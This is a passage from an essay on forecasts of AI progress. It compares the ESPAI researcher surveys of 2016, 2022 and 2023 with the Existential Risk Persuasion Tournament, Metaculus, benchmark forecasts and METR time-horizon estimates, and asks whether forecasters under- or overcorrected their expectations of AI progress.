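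Laundry is a better guide to whether physical tasks are being automated later than forecast, because companies are spending heavily on robots that can do it. The 2016 survey's forecast of 2021 or 2022 was clearly too early. The 2022 survey's median forecast was 2027, which is now close. Robots can fold clothes, but it is mostly their speed and reliability that remain in question. The 2023 survey's forecast was slightly later. If robots can fold clothes as fast as shop staff in 2027 or 2028, the 2022 forecast will have been about right and the small revision in 2023 harmless.

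### The 2016 dates and the wrong turn in 2022

Only the 2016 survey is old enough that many of its near-term dates have passed. Levermore scored its forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. As of February 2023, the 2016 respondents scored 0.21.

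He then tested whether they had been too early or too late in general, by stretching or shrinking all their waits:

| Change to every 2016 forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Waits 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Waits 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| Waits divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Waits divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

None of the shifts improved the score, though one should have if the respondents had been consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic. The shuffled version scored worst, so researchers in 2016 also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

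The table makes the original forecasts look more precise than they were. Levermore scored them at 5.5 years and rounded each probability down to the nearest one that respondents had stated, so a task with a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 years counts as 10%. Four tasks had their 50% point at exactly 5 years and laundry had it at 5.5, so making the waits 1.2 times as long pushes all five past the cutoff and drops their probabilities from 50% to 10%. With smooth curves, the scores would change more gradually. The shuffled score also comes from a single random draw. But it is believable that the forecasts had no large bias in either direction, because Levermore judged that ten tasks had been met and the forecasts implied about nine.

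As of early 2023, the 2016 dates had needed no general correction, but the 2022 respondents had moved most of them later. Of the nine tasks that Alexander counts as done by 2023, eight had been given later dates, and all nine were done before their new dates, so the changes made these forecasts worse on the whole.

The revision was positive and the error negative, which would count as overcorrection in the regression. But many researchers probably gave the usual number of years without considering news, so the term is misleading because it implies that they reacted too strongly to it.

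We can run the regression for this revision because Alexander gives exact medians for both surveys. For the nine finished tasks, β is about −0.5. Adding Putnam, the theorems and the 5 km race, with 2025 and 2026 as the years of success, raises it to almost exactly zero. The theorem task accounts for most of this change, because its forecast date had moved 29 years earlier and was still 11 years too late. All 12 errors are negative because every task was done before its forecast date. Since the result depends so heavily on one task, we can learn very little from it about researchers' general habits.

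The 2023 forecasts partly corrected the earlier errors. Levermore had found that AI progressed faster in text and code, and slower in games and robotics, than the 2016 forecasts predicted. After ChatGPT's release, researchers moved their dates in roughly those directions. For most tasks, they revised in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

### How other forecasters did

Machine learning researchers were not unusually slow to correct their forecasts. At least until 2023, professional forecasters made similar errors despite having more time, more feedback and money at stake.

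#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best comparison with the 2022 survey is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term political and economic questions. Over four months they argued in teams and wrote out their reasons, and they could win prizes. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

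Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the XPT forecasters' dates for "advanced AI", a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a hard Atari game quickly. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. ESPAI respondents had also said 2060 that summer, but for HLMI, which requires machines to do *every* task better than people. The superforecasters were therefore considerably more conservative than the machine learning researchers.

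One of their arguments for late dates was that people such as Ray Kurzweil had been too optimistic in past forecasts of advanced AI. Adjusting for past errors is sensible, but here the adjustment was in the wrong direction. When the Institute scored the tournament's near-term questions in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of about 10%, and AI experts about 25%. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

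Discussion did not bring the groups closer to the right answer either. On the advanced AI question, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, but they converged on a date that now looks late. The spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

#### Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from hundreds of users, changed through many small revisions instead of one large one. Its stricter question on general AI includes robotic skills such as assembling a model car. In 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, the forecast was that such AI was about 50 years away. The forecast date was 2040 when the XPT closed, 2031 in December 2024 and 2033 by February 2026.

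Before the slip, the forecast moved decades earlier and then kept moving earlier, which is the pattern Nordhaus warned about. Someone who looked at the trend in 2022 could have guessed that the date would move earlier again. But this is only one question, the respondents changed over time, and a few years of large surprises could produce the same pattern by chance.

Metaculus's forecast slipped by only two years, to 2033, over about fourteen months. Most of that slip could come from the passage of time, so it isn't good evidence that Metaculus had overcorrected.

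80,000 Hours treats the XPT and Metaculus questions as having the same definition. Hadshar says the XPT question is stricter than one Metaculus question and less strict than another. On 31 October 2022, Metaculus users forecast 2028 for the less strict of their two questions and 2040 for the stricter one. Both dates were at least 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' forecast, and much less of the later news surprised Metaculus users.

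#### Benchmark forecasts

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner, often within a year or so. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated it even more.

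Repeated errors in one direction are stronger evidence of undercorrection than any single miss, because the forecasters in the later contest could see the earlier results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats this as a persistent pattern, but forecasts for 2025 don't fit it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
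|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python code) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The first forecast was almost exactly right and the second was too high, so these forecasters had apparently learned to expect fast progress. ESPAI respondents may not have learned as much, because people who choose to answer a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow the field more closely than the average conference author.

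#### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute is now running a three-year survey, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that largely avoids the problem of a changed sample by repeatedly questioning the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the summer of 2025, the panel's members estimated how large an effect AI would have by 2040. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters gave higher estimates. One upward revision is compatible with rational forecasting, but if the panel keeps revising upward until it ends, that will be much better evidence of undercorrection than anything in the ESPAI data.

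The panel also forecast *time horizons*, a measure from the evaluation group METR. An 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI completes four times out of five. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting point of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and these median forecasts:

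| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of 2022. Apparently, either they had corrected their forecasts more than the experts had, or the Institute had recruited different people.

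These forecasts may also prove too cautious. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become more than seven hours by the end of December, close to the median expert's forecast for 2030. METR's figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time, and it comes partly from a new set of tasks, so the 80% horizon may have grown more slowly.
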